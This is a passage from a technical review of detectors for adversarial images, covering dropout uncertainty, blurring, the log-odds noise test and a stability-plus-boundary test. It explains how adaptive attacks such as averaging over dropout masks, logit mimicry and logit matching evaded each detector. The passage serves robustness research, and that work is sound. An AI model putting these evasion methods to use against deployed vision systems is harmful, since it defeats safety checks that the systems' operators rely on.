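Feature squeezing changes the image, but the detector that Feinman, Curtin and colleagues proposed in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) changes the network. It runs one image through many randomly thinned copies of the network and treats disagreement among their predictions as a sign of an attack. Carlini and Wagner defeated it in 2017, though it was the hardest to defeat of the ten detectors they attacked.

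### Measuring the disagreement

Dropout is a training technique. At each step it switches off a random selection of the network's units, so that the network cannot come to depend on any few of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends, but Feinman and colleagues left it on. With their dropout rate of 0.5, each pass loses about half the units in the affected layers, and a different half each time. If Fᵢ(x) is the list of class probabilities from pass i, then after n passes the detection statistic is

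U(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ(x)‖² − ‖ (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ(x) ‖².

Dropout uncertainty is the variance of each class's probability across the passes, summed over the classes. Feinman and colleagues took the mean over classes instead, which only changes the scale, and used 50 passes. Carlini and Wagner used 30 and found that the exact number hardly matters above 20.

In an example with two classes and four passes, the probabilities of "truck" for an ordinary photograph are 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.96, so U is 0.0001. The probabilities of "frog" for an adversarial copy are 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. For the copy, the first term of the formula is 0.69 and the second is 0.505, so U is 0.185. With Carlini and Wagner's threshold of 0.02, the detector accepts the photograph and rejects the copy.

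### Why adversarial images should cause disagreement

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural images are thought to occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Feinman and colleagues assumed that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off this surface, since it changes the network's label, say from truck to frog, without making the image look like a frog. The network was not trained on images that lie off the surface.

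Dropout offers a way to detect images that lie off the data manifold. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2015 that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which keeps many functions that fit the training data instead of just one. Those functions agree near the data but may differ elsewhere, so their predictions should vary more for images off the manifold.

*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reported the same pattern at about the same time. Its dropout networks mislabelled adversarial digits, but with high uncertainty. When an iterative attack did make the networks classify a digit as a zero with high confidence, the image had come to look like a zero. If that were true in general, nobody could evade the detector without visibly changing the image.

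Feinman and colleagues paired the dropout test with kernel density estimation. This method compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class, and gives a low density if they are far apart. The researchers hoped dropout would catch adversarial images whose activations are close to those of the wrong class, where the density looks normal.

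### Results against static attacks

The original tests used four attacks, including two versions of BIM. BIM-A stops as soon as the label flips, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps and ends well past the decision boundary. The C&W attack was the L0 version. The table shows how often each attack raised the dropout uncertainty above that of the original image. It also shows how well a combined detector, trained on adversarial examples to use both uncertainty and density, separated adversarial images from non-adversarial ones. The combined detector is measured by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random non-adversarial one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

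| Dataset | Measure | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uncertainty rose | 92.2% | 99.2% | 60.7% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | AUC, combined | 90.6% | 97.2% | 82.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uncertainty rose | 74.7% | 83.4% | 4.0% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUC, combined | 72.2% | 81.1% | 95.4% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| SVHN | AUC, combined | 89.0% | 82.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 92.8% |

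Across all attacks combined, the detector's AUC was 92.6 per cent on MNIST, 85.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 90.2 per cent on SVHN. The non-adversarial images included copies with random noise as large as the attack's perturbation, so the detector could not do well just by detecting noise.

The 4.0 per cent for BIM-B on CIFAR-10 was an early sign of trouble, because these images were nearly always *less* uncertain than the originals. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) later tested dropout uncertainty without the density estimate. A detector trained and tested on BIM-B reached an AUC of 97.3 per cent on CIFAR-10. When it was trained on the one-step fast gradient attack instead, its AUC on BIM-B was 2.65 per cent, almost exactly the reverse. The first detector must have learned that low uncertainty marks an attack, and the second that high uncertainty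 does. An image that lies far beyond the boundary keeps its wrong label even if half the units drop out, so an attacker could beat a threshold on U by running the attack for longer, even without knowing the threshold was there.

Aldahdooh and colleagues retested the combined detector against a wider range of static attacks and found average detection rates of 53 per cent on MNIST, 46 on CIFAR-10, 49 on SVHN and 31 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They too suspected that adversarial images often had lower dropout uncertainty than clean ones. Their averages may slightly understate how well dropout itself detects attacks, because the trained detector accepted every image, adversarial or not, in several of the Tiny ImageNet tests. They attributed this partly to a badly tuned density estimate.

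### Three levels of attacker knowledge

Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from seven papers and considered three attackers for each:

- A zero-knowledge attacker mounts a static attack.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker mounts an adaptive attack and has the detector's trained parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the design and the training method but not the parameters, and so attacks a substitute trained on separate data.

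The last test, in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the detector, matters only if the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack works. If an attacker can evade the detector without knowing about it, an attacker with partial knowledge can too, and if full knowledge is not enough to evade it, partial knowledge will not be enough either.

Dropout did well against the zero-knowledge attacker. On MNIST it caught 96 per cent of FGSM and JSMA examples with under 1 per cent false positives, and 75 per cent of C&W examples. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95 per cent of C&W examples, though Carlini and Wagner gave no false positive rate for this. Several other detectors failed against this attacker on CIFAR-10. Feinman and colleagues' own density test was useless there because 80 per cent of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals.

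### Fooling every thinned network at once

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on dropout mostly failed. They added "adversarial" as an eleventh class, which scored highest whenever U exceeded the threshold, and ran the C&W attack on this enlarged classifier. The same kind of construction had defeated a detector network every time, but the dropout test still caught 60 per cent of the results. They traced the failure to the loss, because the C&W attack uses a single constant c to balance distortion against the loss, and no value of c works if the loss varies by orders of magnitude. Logits vary fairly little, but U depends on probabilities, which barely move near 0 or 1 and change quickly in between. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped there, the detector would have appeared to survive an adaptive attack.

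Instead they dropped U from the loss altogether. They drew K random dropout patterns, each of which defines an ordinary network with fixed connections, and attacked all K networks together:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ max( mⱼ(x′) − Zⱼ(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Each term is the usual C&W loss for one of the K networks. If enough thinned networks assign the input to the target class, a newly drawn one probably will too. This is essentially EOT with a fixed set of draws.

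Agreement on the label alone is not quite enough. If half the passes give the target a probability of 0.6 and half give it 0.95, they all choose the same label, but with two classes U is 0.06, three times the threshold. The networks also have to be confident, which a larger κ encourages. No prediction's squared length can exceed 1, so if the target's average probability is q, then

U(x′) ≤ 1 − q².

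At q = 0.99 the limit is 0.0199, just under the threshold of 0.02. An attacker who makes the average prediction 99 per cent confident therefore passes the detector.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, pointed out the same weakness in a more principled statistic, the mutual information between the label and the network's weights. It equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the variance in U is the leading term of its series expansion. Because the subtracted entropy cannot be negative, the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so it must be low when the average prediction is confident.

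The new attack evaded the dropout test 98 per cent of the time, though Carlini and Wagner did not say whether this figure was for MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both. On MNIST, the mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.68, where a person might begin to notice the change. They called this the largest distortion that any of the ten detectors required, although they reported 3.81 for the density test on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion rose about fivefold to 1.1, a change they judged imperceptible. A distortion of 1.1 is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 5 brightness steps.

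The limited-knowledge attacker did almost as well. Examples made on a substitute MNIST network fooled the defender's network 90 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent once the distortion rose to 4.23. The attacker already had to succeed without knowing which units would drop out, which is much like not knowing the network's weights. Carlini and Wagner counted it as a success for the defence that an attacker with full access had to work nearly as hard as one without. They called dropout the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken", and randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

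### Mean blurring

The smoothing method among the ten fared much worse. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) built a detector from statistics of a network's inner layers and suggested blurring flagged images to recover the right label. In an experiment they called "overly simplistic", a 3 × 3 average raised the share of adversarial ImageNet pictures with the true label among the network's top five guesses from almost nothing to 73.0 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent for unaltered pictures. A 5 × 5 average raised it to only 68.0 per cent.

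Carlini and Wagner defeated this blur, with no extra distortion, by treating it as one more layer of the network. Each blurred pixel is the average of nine input pixels, so its slope with respect to each is 1/9 and gradients pass through easily. The blur is also the same every time, so the attacker has only one known network to fool. With dropout, the attacker faces many possible networks, and the detector chooses among them at random.

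This test did not cover a detector that compares the predictions before and after blurring. To evade such a detector, the attacker would have to fool the network on both images, as He and colleagues did with the median filter.

### Harder to attack, but no longer detecting

When the attacker averaged over dropout patterns, the detection rate fell from 75 per cent on MNIST and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10 to a few per cent at most. Dropout still forced the attacker to change the image more, but this is a gain in robustness, which is easy to confuse with detection. A fivefold increase in distortion does not help an operator who relies on detection if the detector misses the attack and the change remains invisible.

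Forcing an attacker to use more distortion does help if the amount needed exceeds the attacker's limit. An attacker limited to an L2 change of 0.5 cannot use a CIFAR-10 adversarial example that needs 1.1. But 1.1 is the average that one attack needed in 2017, and a better attack might need less.

The dropout test also helped only against attackers with full access. When Carlini and Wagner attacked an undefended MNIST network through a substitute, they needed a mean distortion of 5.1 to reach a 98 per cent success rate. They needed only 4.23 to reach the same rate against the dropout test. The networks may have differed, but these results show no sign that dropout hindered an attacker who lacked the weights. Averaging over many thinned networks may even have produced examples that transfer better.

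Later work used a fixed budget, which gives a clearer answer. Smith and Gal had reported that dropout uncertainty could detect attacks on realistic photographs of cats and dogs. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined their code and found several errors. In one, the code applied softmax to outputs that were already probabilities, which weakened the attack. In another, it cropped the noisy comparison images incorrectly, which made the detector look better than it was. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than chance.

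Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests, with L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, rejected the most uncertain images first, and averaged the classifier's accuracy on the rest over every rejection rate from 0 to 99 per cent. A perfect detector scores 87.5 per cent on this measure, a random one scores 50 per cent, and one that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5 per cent.

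| Attack on the dropout network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.3% | 77.0% |
| PGD against the classifier only | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| PGD against the classifier, then against the uncertainty | 27.3% | 19.7% |

Dropout uncertainty still works against FGSM, which takes a single step. Against PGD it does much worse than chance, because it mostly rejects clean images. Changing the attack to target the uncertainty as well makes little difference. This fits the limit on U above, because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, so it tends to produce confident mistakes.

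Feng and colleagues advise attackers to use the loss of the average prediction rather than the average of the networks' separate losses. Suppose one thinned network gives the true label a probability of one in a million and another gives it 0.98. The average cross-entropy loss is high, at 6.9, but the average prediction gives the true label a probability of 0.49. One badly fooled network can therefore make an attack look more successful than it is. Carlini and Wagner's sum largely avoids this problem because κ caps how much each network can contribute.

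Attackers can also raise uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested both raising and lowering it on a small Bayesian network trained by a method other than dropout. Raising it was easier, so an attacker might also disable such a detector by flooding its operator with false alarms.

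## The log-odds test, which measures how class scores move under noise

Feature squeezing and the dropout test can both miss a confident mistake because they compare probabilities. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) compared logits instead, which can change a lot while a probability stays close to 1. They also looked at which class's logit rises relative to the predicted class's under noise, since that class is often the true one.

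They presented the detector at the machine-learning conference ICML in June 2019. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99 per cent of static PGD attacks, with under 1 per cent false positives, and 71 per cent of the examples from an adaptive attack they built themselves. By the end of July another team had published an attack that the detector caught only 2 per cent of the time.

### How the test works

For an image x, let p be the class that the network predicts and i any other class. The log-odds of i against p are the difference between their logits:

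oᵢ(x) = Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ₚ.

They are negative, because p has the highest logit. The detector adds random noise η to the image many times and computes the average rise in the log-odds:

gᵢ(x) = E[ oᵢ(x + η) − oᵢ(x) ],

where E stands for the average over the noise. The class p stays fixed as the label of the image without noise, even if some of the noisy copies get a different label.

Noise tends to make a network less certain, so the log-odds usually rise a little on ordinary images too. The size of the rise depends on the two classes, since a network confuses some pairs more easily than others. For each pair, Roth and colleagues therefore measured the mean rise μₚᵢ and its standard deviation σₚᵢ on training images whose true class is p. The standardised score is

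sᵢ(x) = ( gᵢ(x) − μₚᵢ ) / σₚᵢ.

Each pair also has its own threshold τₚᵢ, and the detector rejects the image if

sᵢ(x) ≥ τₚᵢ for at least one class i.

With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, but an image has one predicted class and so needs only nine comparisons. The detector can also suggest a corrected label, which is the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most.

Suppose an attacker has made the network classify a truck as a frog. Without noise, the truck score is 4 below the frog score, so the log-odds of truck against frog are −4. On the noisy copies they average −1, a rise of 3. If noise raises the same log-odds by an average of 0.5 on ordinary frog photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the test score is (3 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 5. With a threshold of 2, the detector rejects the image, and if no other class exceeds its threshold by more than 3, the corrected label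 is truck. The truck score is still 1 below the frog score on the average noisy copy, so a defender who only classified the noisy copies would usually get "frog" again. Roth and colleagues likewise found that noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other wrongly rejected class, but never made it the highest.

A score of 5 is even more unusual for an ordinary image than it sounds, because the standard deviation σₚᵢ includes the variation between single draws of noise. The detector averages over many draws, which removes most of that variation, so the averaged scores of ordinary images lie closer together than the scores of single noisy copies.

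Roth and colleagues set the thresholds on a separate set of ordinary and adversarial images to maximise the detection rate while keeping false positives under 1 per cent (5 per cent in some later tests). They call the test independent of the attack, but its calibration uses adversarial examples, which feature squeezing does not need.

The full detector is also slow. In their appendix, Roth and colleagues describe drawing noise from uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli distributions at several strengths, with 256 noisy copies for each combination of distribution and strength. The detector tests each combination separately and takes a majority vote. Using only the best combination and fewer copies made each decision about ten times faster and reduced detection only slightly.

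### Adversarial cones

The designers conjecture that standard attacks fit the perturbation too closely to one particular image. Adding noise to an adversarial image gives the same result as adding the adversarial perturbation to a noisy copy of the original, because the order of addition does not matter. A perturbation tuned to the exact original should work less well on the noisy copy, so the true class's score should rise somewhat relative to the wrong class's.

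The last layer of the network shows what the test measures. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features φ(x), the activations of the last hidden layer, so Z(x)ᵢ = wᵢ · φ(x). For a single draw of noise, the rise in the log-odds is then

oᵢ(x + η) − oᵢ(x) = (wᵢ − wₚ) · ( φ(x + η) − φ(x) ).

This is the movement of the features along the direction that favours class i over class p. Roth and colleagues showed that an attacker who could alter the features directly would do best to move them straight along such a direction, from the true class towards the wrong one. Gradient attacks on the image come close to doing this. Noise should push the features of an adversarial image back along that direction towards the true class, while it should push those of an ordinary image in no particular direction.

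Roth and colleagues examined the area around an adversarial image by taking two-dimensional slices through the space of images. One axis ran from the original image to the adversarial one, and the other ran in a random perpendicular direction. They averaged the probability of the true class over many slices. The adversarial image lay inside a cone-shaped region of wrong predictions, called the adversarial cone, with the true class on either side. The attack keeps working along the cone's axis, but random noise is almost entirely perpendicular to that axis, so it tends to move the image out of the cone.

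Roth and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate how far images lie from the nearest decision boundary, and found that adversarial images were slightly farther away than natural ones, with a mean L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. This counts against the simpler explanation that adversarial images lie closer to a boundary, like the low-confidence C&W examples that a slight blur can undo. On average, PGD crossed the boundary 43 per cent of the way along its path and then kept going.

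These two findings are compatible because the distance to the nearest boundary depends only on the direction that reaches a boundary soonest, while the effect of noise depends on many directions. An image can be relatively far from the nearest boundary even if its predicted class loses much of its lead in most directions.

The adversarial images also stayed close to their originals. With a budget of 8/255, the distance from an adversarial image to its original was about 7.5 per cent of its distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. Roth and colleagues took this as another reason to expect noise to favour the original class over the other candidates.

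All these measurements describe images made by particular attacks, chiefly PGD. They do not show that every adversarial image lies in such a cone, which would have to be nearly true for the detector to catch an attacker who can choose where to end the search.

### Results against static attacks

The main tests used PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. Roth and colleagues chose the smallest budget at which nearly every attack succeeded. The table shows six of their eight networks.

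| Dataset | Network | False positive rate | PGD examples detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

These rates are far better than those of feature squeezing, which caught 55 per cent of BIM examples on CIFAR-10 with about 5 per cent false positives. They also hardly changed whether PGD ran for 10 steps or 1,000. The detector did somewhat worse against the L2 C&W attack on the 7-layer network, catching 91.6 per cent with 4.8 per cent false positives.

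Correction also worked well. Roth and colleagues replaced the simple rule for choosing a label with a small logistic classifier for each predicted class, trained on the standardised scores of PGD examples. PGD had cut the WideResNet's accuracy from 96.2 to 2.6 per cent. Detection and correction raised accuracy on PGD examples to 92.7 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary images only to 96.0 per cent. The 7-layer network reached 77.9 per cent on C&W examples.

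Roth and colleagues compared these results with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. An adversarially trained WideResNet correctly labelled 87.3 per cent of ordinary images but only 55.2 per cent of PGD examples. The comparison was unequal because an adversarially trained network has no separate detector, so PGD attacks the whole defence, whereas the PGD attack on the log-odds test ignored the detector.

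### The designers' adaptive attack

Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector. They ran PGD on the classifier's loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, with the same noise the detector used. The idea came from Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout, which had fooled many thinned networks at once.

| CIFAR-10 network | False positive rate | Attacks detected | Accuracy under attack, undefended | Accuracy under attack, with correction |
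|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 4.5% | 71.4% | 2.8% | 56.0% |
| 7-layer network | 2.8% | 75.5% | 3.6% | 56.6% |
| 4-layer network | 4.1% | 81.3% | 14.5% | 56.5% |

They called these rates remarkably high, and noted that the dropout test had caught only 2 per cent of attacks in a comparable setting. But the detection rate on the WideResNet had fallen from 99.1 to 71.4 per cent even with many more false positives allowed, so the detector had weakened more than those two figures suggest. Its corrected accuracy of 56.0 per cent was now about the same as the adversarially trained network's 55.2 per cent.

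The result also depended on this attack being the best available. Roth and colleagues had tried running gradients through the statistical test itself, and reported that averaging over noise worked better. They should have taken this as a sign that the attack through the test used a loss that gradient descent could not optimise well, a problem that Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout also had.

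### Why averaging over noise was the wrong attack

Both teams that later defeated the detector objected to the loss in this attack. Tramèr and colleagues made the problem clear by splitting the statistic into two parts. Before standardisation, for any rival class i,

gᵢ(x) = ( Z(x)ₚ − Z(x)ᵢ ) − E[ Z(x + η)ₚ − Z(x + η)ᵢ ].

The detector compares the predicted class's lead without noise to its average lead with noise, and rejects an image when the first exceeds the second by too much. An attack can therefore fail because the image is too fragile, so that its lead with noise is small or negative, or because its lead without noise is too large.

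The invented numbers below show how each kind of attack fares if the rise on ordinary images has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier example.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Rise in log-odds | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C&W, small margin | 0.1 | −2.9 | 3 | 5 |
| PGD | 20 | 8 | 12 | 23 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 25 | 20 | 5 | 9 |
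| Adversarial image with ordinary logits | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The C&W example lies just past the decision boundary, and noise pushes it back across. PGD makes the network far more confident than it is on ordinary photographs, so the wrong class has a larger score lead for noise to reduce. Averaging over noise during the attack makes the wrong label more robust. But the loss still rewards a larger lead without limit, so the lead without noise also grows, and the gap between the leads with and without noise can stay wide enough to look suspicious.

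This strategy had worked against the dropout detector because that detector measures the spread of probabilities, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident. The log-odds test uses logits, where high confidence remains visible. The attack that Roth and colleagues borrowed therefore suited the older detector but would push their own statistic the wrong way for an attacker.

### Logit mimicry

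*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) describes an attack called logit mimicry, which aims for ordinary logits instead of maximising the wrong class's lead. Each class has a logit profile, which is the set of logits typical of ordinary images in that class. The attack's loss is the distance between the adversarial image's logits and the wrong class's profile, and the attack reduces this distance while staying within the budget.

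An ordinary frog photograph might have a logit of 9 for frog, 5 for cat and −2 for truck. PGD may raise the frog logit to 25 without controlling the others. A mimicry attack that starts from a truck photograph aims for 9, 5 and −2, and is penalized as much for overshooting as for falling short. If it succeeds, frog's lead over every other class is normal, and if noise also reduces that lead by a normal amount, the log-odds test does not flag the image.

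Hosseini and colleagues attacked a 56-layer ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 8/255. At a noise level of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the log-odds test caught 99.9 per cent of the static attacks but only 2.2 per cent of the mimicry attacks. The detector was therefore less likely to reject a mimicry image than an ordinary photograph, as He and colleagues had found with feature squeezing on CIFAR-10.

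Mimicry also prevents the correction, because the method uses the corrected label only after the detector rejects an image. An adversarial image that passes the detector keeps its wrong label.

### Retraining the detector on the mimics

Hosseini and colleagues also built a stronger version of the log-odds test, in case the original failed only because it read the logits crudely. They replaced its fixed statistical rule with a classifier trained to tell adversarial logits from ordinary ones. The classifier outperformed the original test against static attacks but did no better against mimicry, where it caught less than 1.6 per cent of adversarial examples at a 5 per cent false positive rate.

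Hosseini and colleagues then trained the detector on mimicry examples, and it caught 62.7 per cent of them. The imitation was imperfect, and a detector trained on enough examples could learn the remaining differences. But this test again used a fixed attack. When they changed the attack to target the retrained detector, the detection rate dropped to 1.7 per cent.

The last step repeated the process, training the detector against attacks that adapted to it as it learned. Adversarial training uses the same approach for classifiers with some success, but the final detector caught only 2.9 per cent of new adaptive attacks.

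Hosseini and colleagues concluded that the statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. That conclusion is broad for a study of one type of network and one dataset, but the retraining results make it more convincing than a single successful attack would. A detector that learned its own rule from the logits also failed, so the problem was not just a poor choice of statistic or threshold.

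The small number of logits probably helped the attacker, who can adjust 3,072 colour values on a CIFAR-10 image and has only ten logits to match, which leaves few places where a discrepancy could appear. Roth and colleagues had argued the opposite in their appendix. They said their logistic classifiers would be hard to attack because they were shallow and had few inputs, all of which depended on random noise. But the average effect of the noise is predictable, and the detector measures that average.

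### Matching the logits of one real image

Tramèr and colleagues independently found nearly the same attack when they re-examined the detector, one of thirteen defences they studied. They chose defences that had been accepted at leading machine-learning conferences and that each illustrated a different idea. They reported on every defence they originally selected, so the thirteen successes were not picked from a larger set of attempts.

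For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, listed reasons the original tests might have been too weak, and built attacks to check those reasons. They also described their failed attempts. Earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this encouraged designers to reuse a known attack without asking whether it suited their own defence. The designers of twelve defences accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

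None of the attacks needed a new technique. The usual problem was a poor loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they recommend the simplest consistent loss that gradient descent can optimise. Roth and colleagues had used an inconsistent loss. Past a certain point, raising it made an image easier to detect, so even a perfect optimiser could have produced images that failed to evade detection.

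Their attack on the log-odds test does not need a profile for each class. It takes a single ordinary image x* from another class and runs PGD to minimise

‖ Z(x′) − Z(x*) ‖².

The attack was run against the designers' code for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, and it fooled the classifier every time. With one source of noise, the detector caught 17 per cent of the adversarial images. With ten, which required computing logits for thousands of noisy copies of each image, it caught only 10 per cent. Each of the ten tests had to be more lenient to keep the overall false positive rate fixed, and the extra noise sources evidently did not make up for that.

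This first version of the attack ignored noise, yet it did much better than the designers' attack, which averaged over 100 noisy copies and which the detector caught 71.4 per cent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the logit-matching loss over noise. With the right loss, averaging reduced the detection rate to zero, below the false positive rate, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time.

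The results also weaken the cone explanation. If the true class surrounded every adversarial image as Roth and colleagues described, noise should have exposed the logit-matched images too, but most of them passed even though the attack was not designed to resist noise. Much of what the detector picked up seems to have been the excessive confidence of PGD examples, and the cones seem to be a feature of those examples more than of adversarial images in general. Repeating the cone plots for logit-matched images would have tested this directly, but nobody did so.

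Tramèr and colleagues saw few warning signs in the original evaluation, partly because it reported little besides detection rates. Reporting the lead separately with and without noise would have revealed the overconfidence at once. They described the detector with the paired tests of stability and closeness to the boundary, which they defeated with a different attack, as an example of a common misconception. Its designers had found a peculiarity in the output of standard attacks and assumed that all adversarial examples would share it.

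Tramèr and colleagues did not try the log-odds test on a classifier with adversarial training. They expected logit matching to work poorly against this combination, because earlier work had found that it is hard to give an image the logits of another class when the classifier has had such training. They left open how well the combination would detect attacks, and whether a loss that targeted the lead more directly would defeat it. Any resistance would come at least partly from the classifier.

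### Attackers who do not have the weights

All the attacks so far used the network's weights. The detector might still be useful against an attacker who lacks them, since logits that match closely on one network may not match on another. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested nine defences, including this one, against attackers who rely on a substitute network.

Mahmood and colleagues used two kinds of attacker. The "pure" black-box attacker trains the substitute on the original training images and labels, and never queries the defence. The "adaptive" attacker uses the defence to label the training images and further images it generates, then trains the substitute on them. "Adaptive" here means only that the substitute learns from the defence's labels. The attacker does not design a loss around the detector, and no attacker in these tests tried to mimic ordinary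 logits.

They measured the change in the share of adversarial images that the defence handled correctly, counting a rejection as correct. The table gives results for adaptive attackers who had different amounts of the original training data. All of them used MIM, an untargeted iterative gradient attack with momentum. It was the most effective of six attacks against the undefended networks. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes.

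| Training data available to attacker | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, with log-odds test | CIFAR-10 gain (points) | Fashion-MNIST gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 89.7% | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 59.7% | 75.8% | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 42.6% | 61.1% | 18.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 39.2% | 58.8% | 19.6 | −0.3 |
| 100% | 25.9% | 57.8% | 31.9 | 2.4 |

The log-odds test's gain averaged 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST. It was one of two defences to gain more than 25 points against any attack on CIFAR-10. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that a detector can hinder this kind of attacker by withholding labels. The attacker discarded any training image the defence rejected, because the substitute model had no class for rejected images.

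But accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 21 points on CIFAR-10, from 92.8 to 71.4 per cent, and by 18 points on Fashion-MNIST. Roth and colleagues had reported a loss of 0.2 points for their WideResNet. Mahmood and colleagues wrote their own implementation, using the original code as a guide, and it clearly behaved differently from the original.

Their calibration figures suggest a possible reason. At a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent, their CIFAR-10 detector gave the right answer on only 0.3 per cent of ordinary images, and at a nominal rate of 80 per cent it was right on 99.3 per cent. Rejecting just 1 per cent of ordinary images would leave accuracy almost unchanged, so the nominal rate must have measured something else, perhaps the share of adversarial images that the detector missed, since they computed the thresholds from the scores of adversarial images.

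The detector rejected so many ordinary images that random rejection would have produced some of the gain. The pure black-box attack allows a rough check, because it does not change with the defence. On CIFAR-10, MIM fooled the undefended network on 61.6 per cent of images. The detector improved on that by 23.3 points, so it stopped about 38 per cent of the attack images that would have worked. It also rejected about 23 per cent of the ordinary images that the network would have labelled correctly, so it did better than chance, but not by much.

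By the same calculation, the detector did worse on Fashion-MNIST than rejecting images at random would have. It stopped about 2 per cent of the successful adversarial images and rejected about 19 per cent of the ordinary images that the network had classified correctly.

The study therefore provides little evidence of how Roth and colleagues' detector, which has a low false positive rate, would perform against an attacker who doesn't have the network's weights. A better test would run a mimicry attack on one or more substitute networks and check whether the resulting examples also produce ordinary-looking logits on the defender's network.

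## Two opposed tests, stability under noise and closeness to the decision boundary

An attacker can get past a noise test by moving an image so far into the wrong class that noise no longer changes the prediction. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, which Shengyuan Hu, Tao Yu and three colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2019, describes a detector designed to catch this tactic. It rejects an image if noise changes the prediction too much or if the label is too hard to change. Natural photographs usually pass both tests. The designers argued that an attacker could make an image pass either test alone but would struggle to make it pass both.

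They designed the detector with an adaptive attacker in mind, and evaluated it against an attack whose loss function had a separate term for each test. On ImageNet the detector caught at least 49 per cent of these attacks, at a false positive rate of 20 per cent. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues examined it as one of thirteen defences and reduced its detection rate to zero with a simpler attack.

### The noise test and the boundary test

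The noise test compares the class probabilities before and after adding Gaussian noise η, which has standard deviation σ in every colour value:

Δ(x) = ‖ F(x) − F(x + η) ‖₁.

This is the feature squeezing score with noise in place of a squeezer. Hu and colleagues chose σ so that the noise would barely affect predictions on ordinary images, which allowed 0.1 for their ImageNet network (a ResNet-101) but only 0.01 for their CIFAR-10 network (a VGG-19).

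The boundary test attacks the image under examination. It runs PGD on the image and counts the steps until the label changes. There are two versions of the count:

- Kₜ is the number of steps that a targeted attack needs to reach a chosen class.
- Kᵤ is the number of steps that an untargeted attack needs to reach any class other than the predicted one.

On ImageNet, both attacks may change each colour value by up to 0.03. The targeted attack uses a step size of 0.005 and stops after 200 steps, while the untargeted attack uses a step size of 0.2 and stops after 1,000. These step sizes multiply the raw gradient. Standard L∞ PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a step size of 0.2 would reach the 0.03 limit in a single step.

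The counts therefore depend on both the steepness of the loss and the distance to the boundary. If the network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99999, the untargeted loss is almost flat, and the first steps hardly move the image even if the boundary is close. The targeted attack does not have this slow start, because its loss is steep when the target class has a probability near zero.

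The detector rejects an image if any of the three measurements exceeds its own threshold. Hu and colleagues reported most results at thresholds that gave overall false positive rates of 10 and 20 per cent. An ordinary image can fail any of the three tests, so each threshold has to be looser than it would be if that test were used alone at the same false positive rate.

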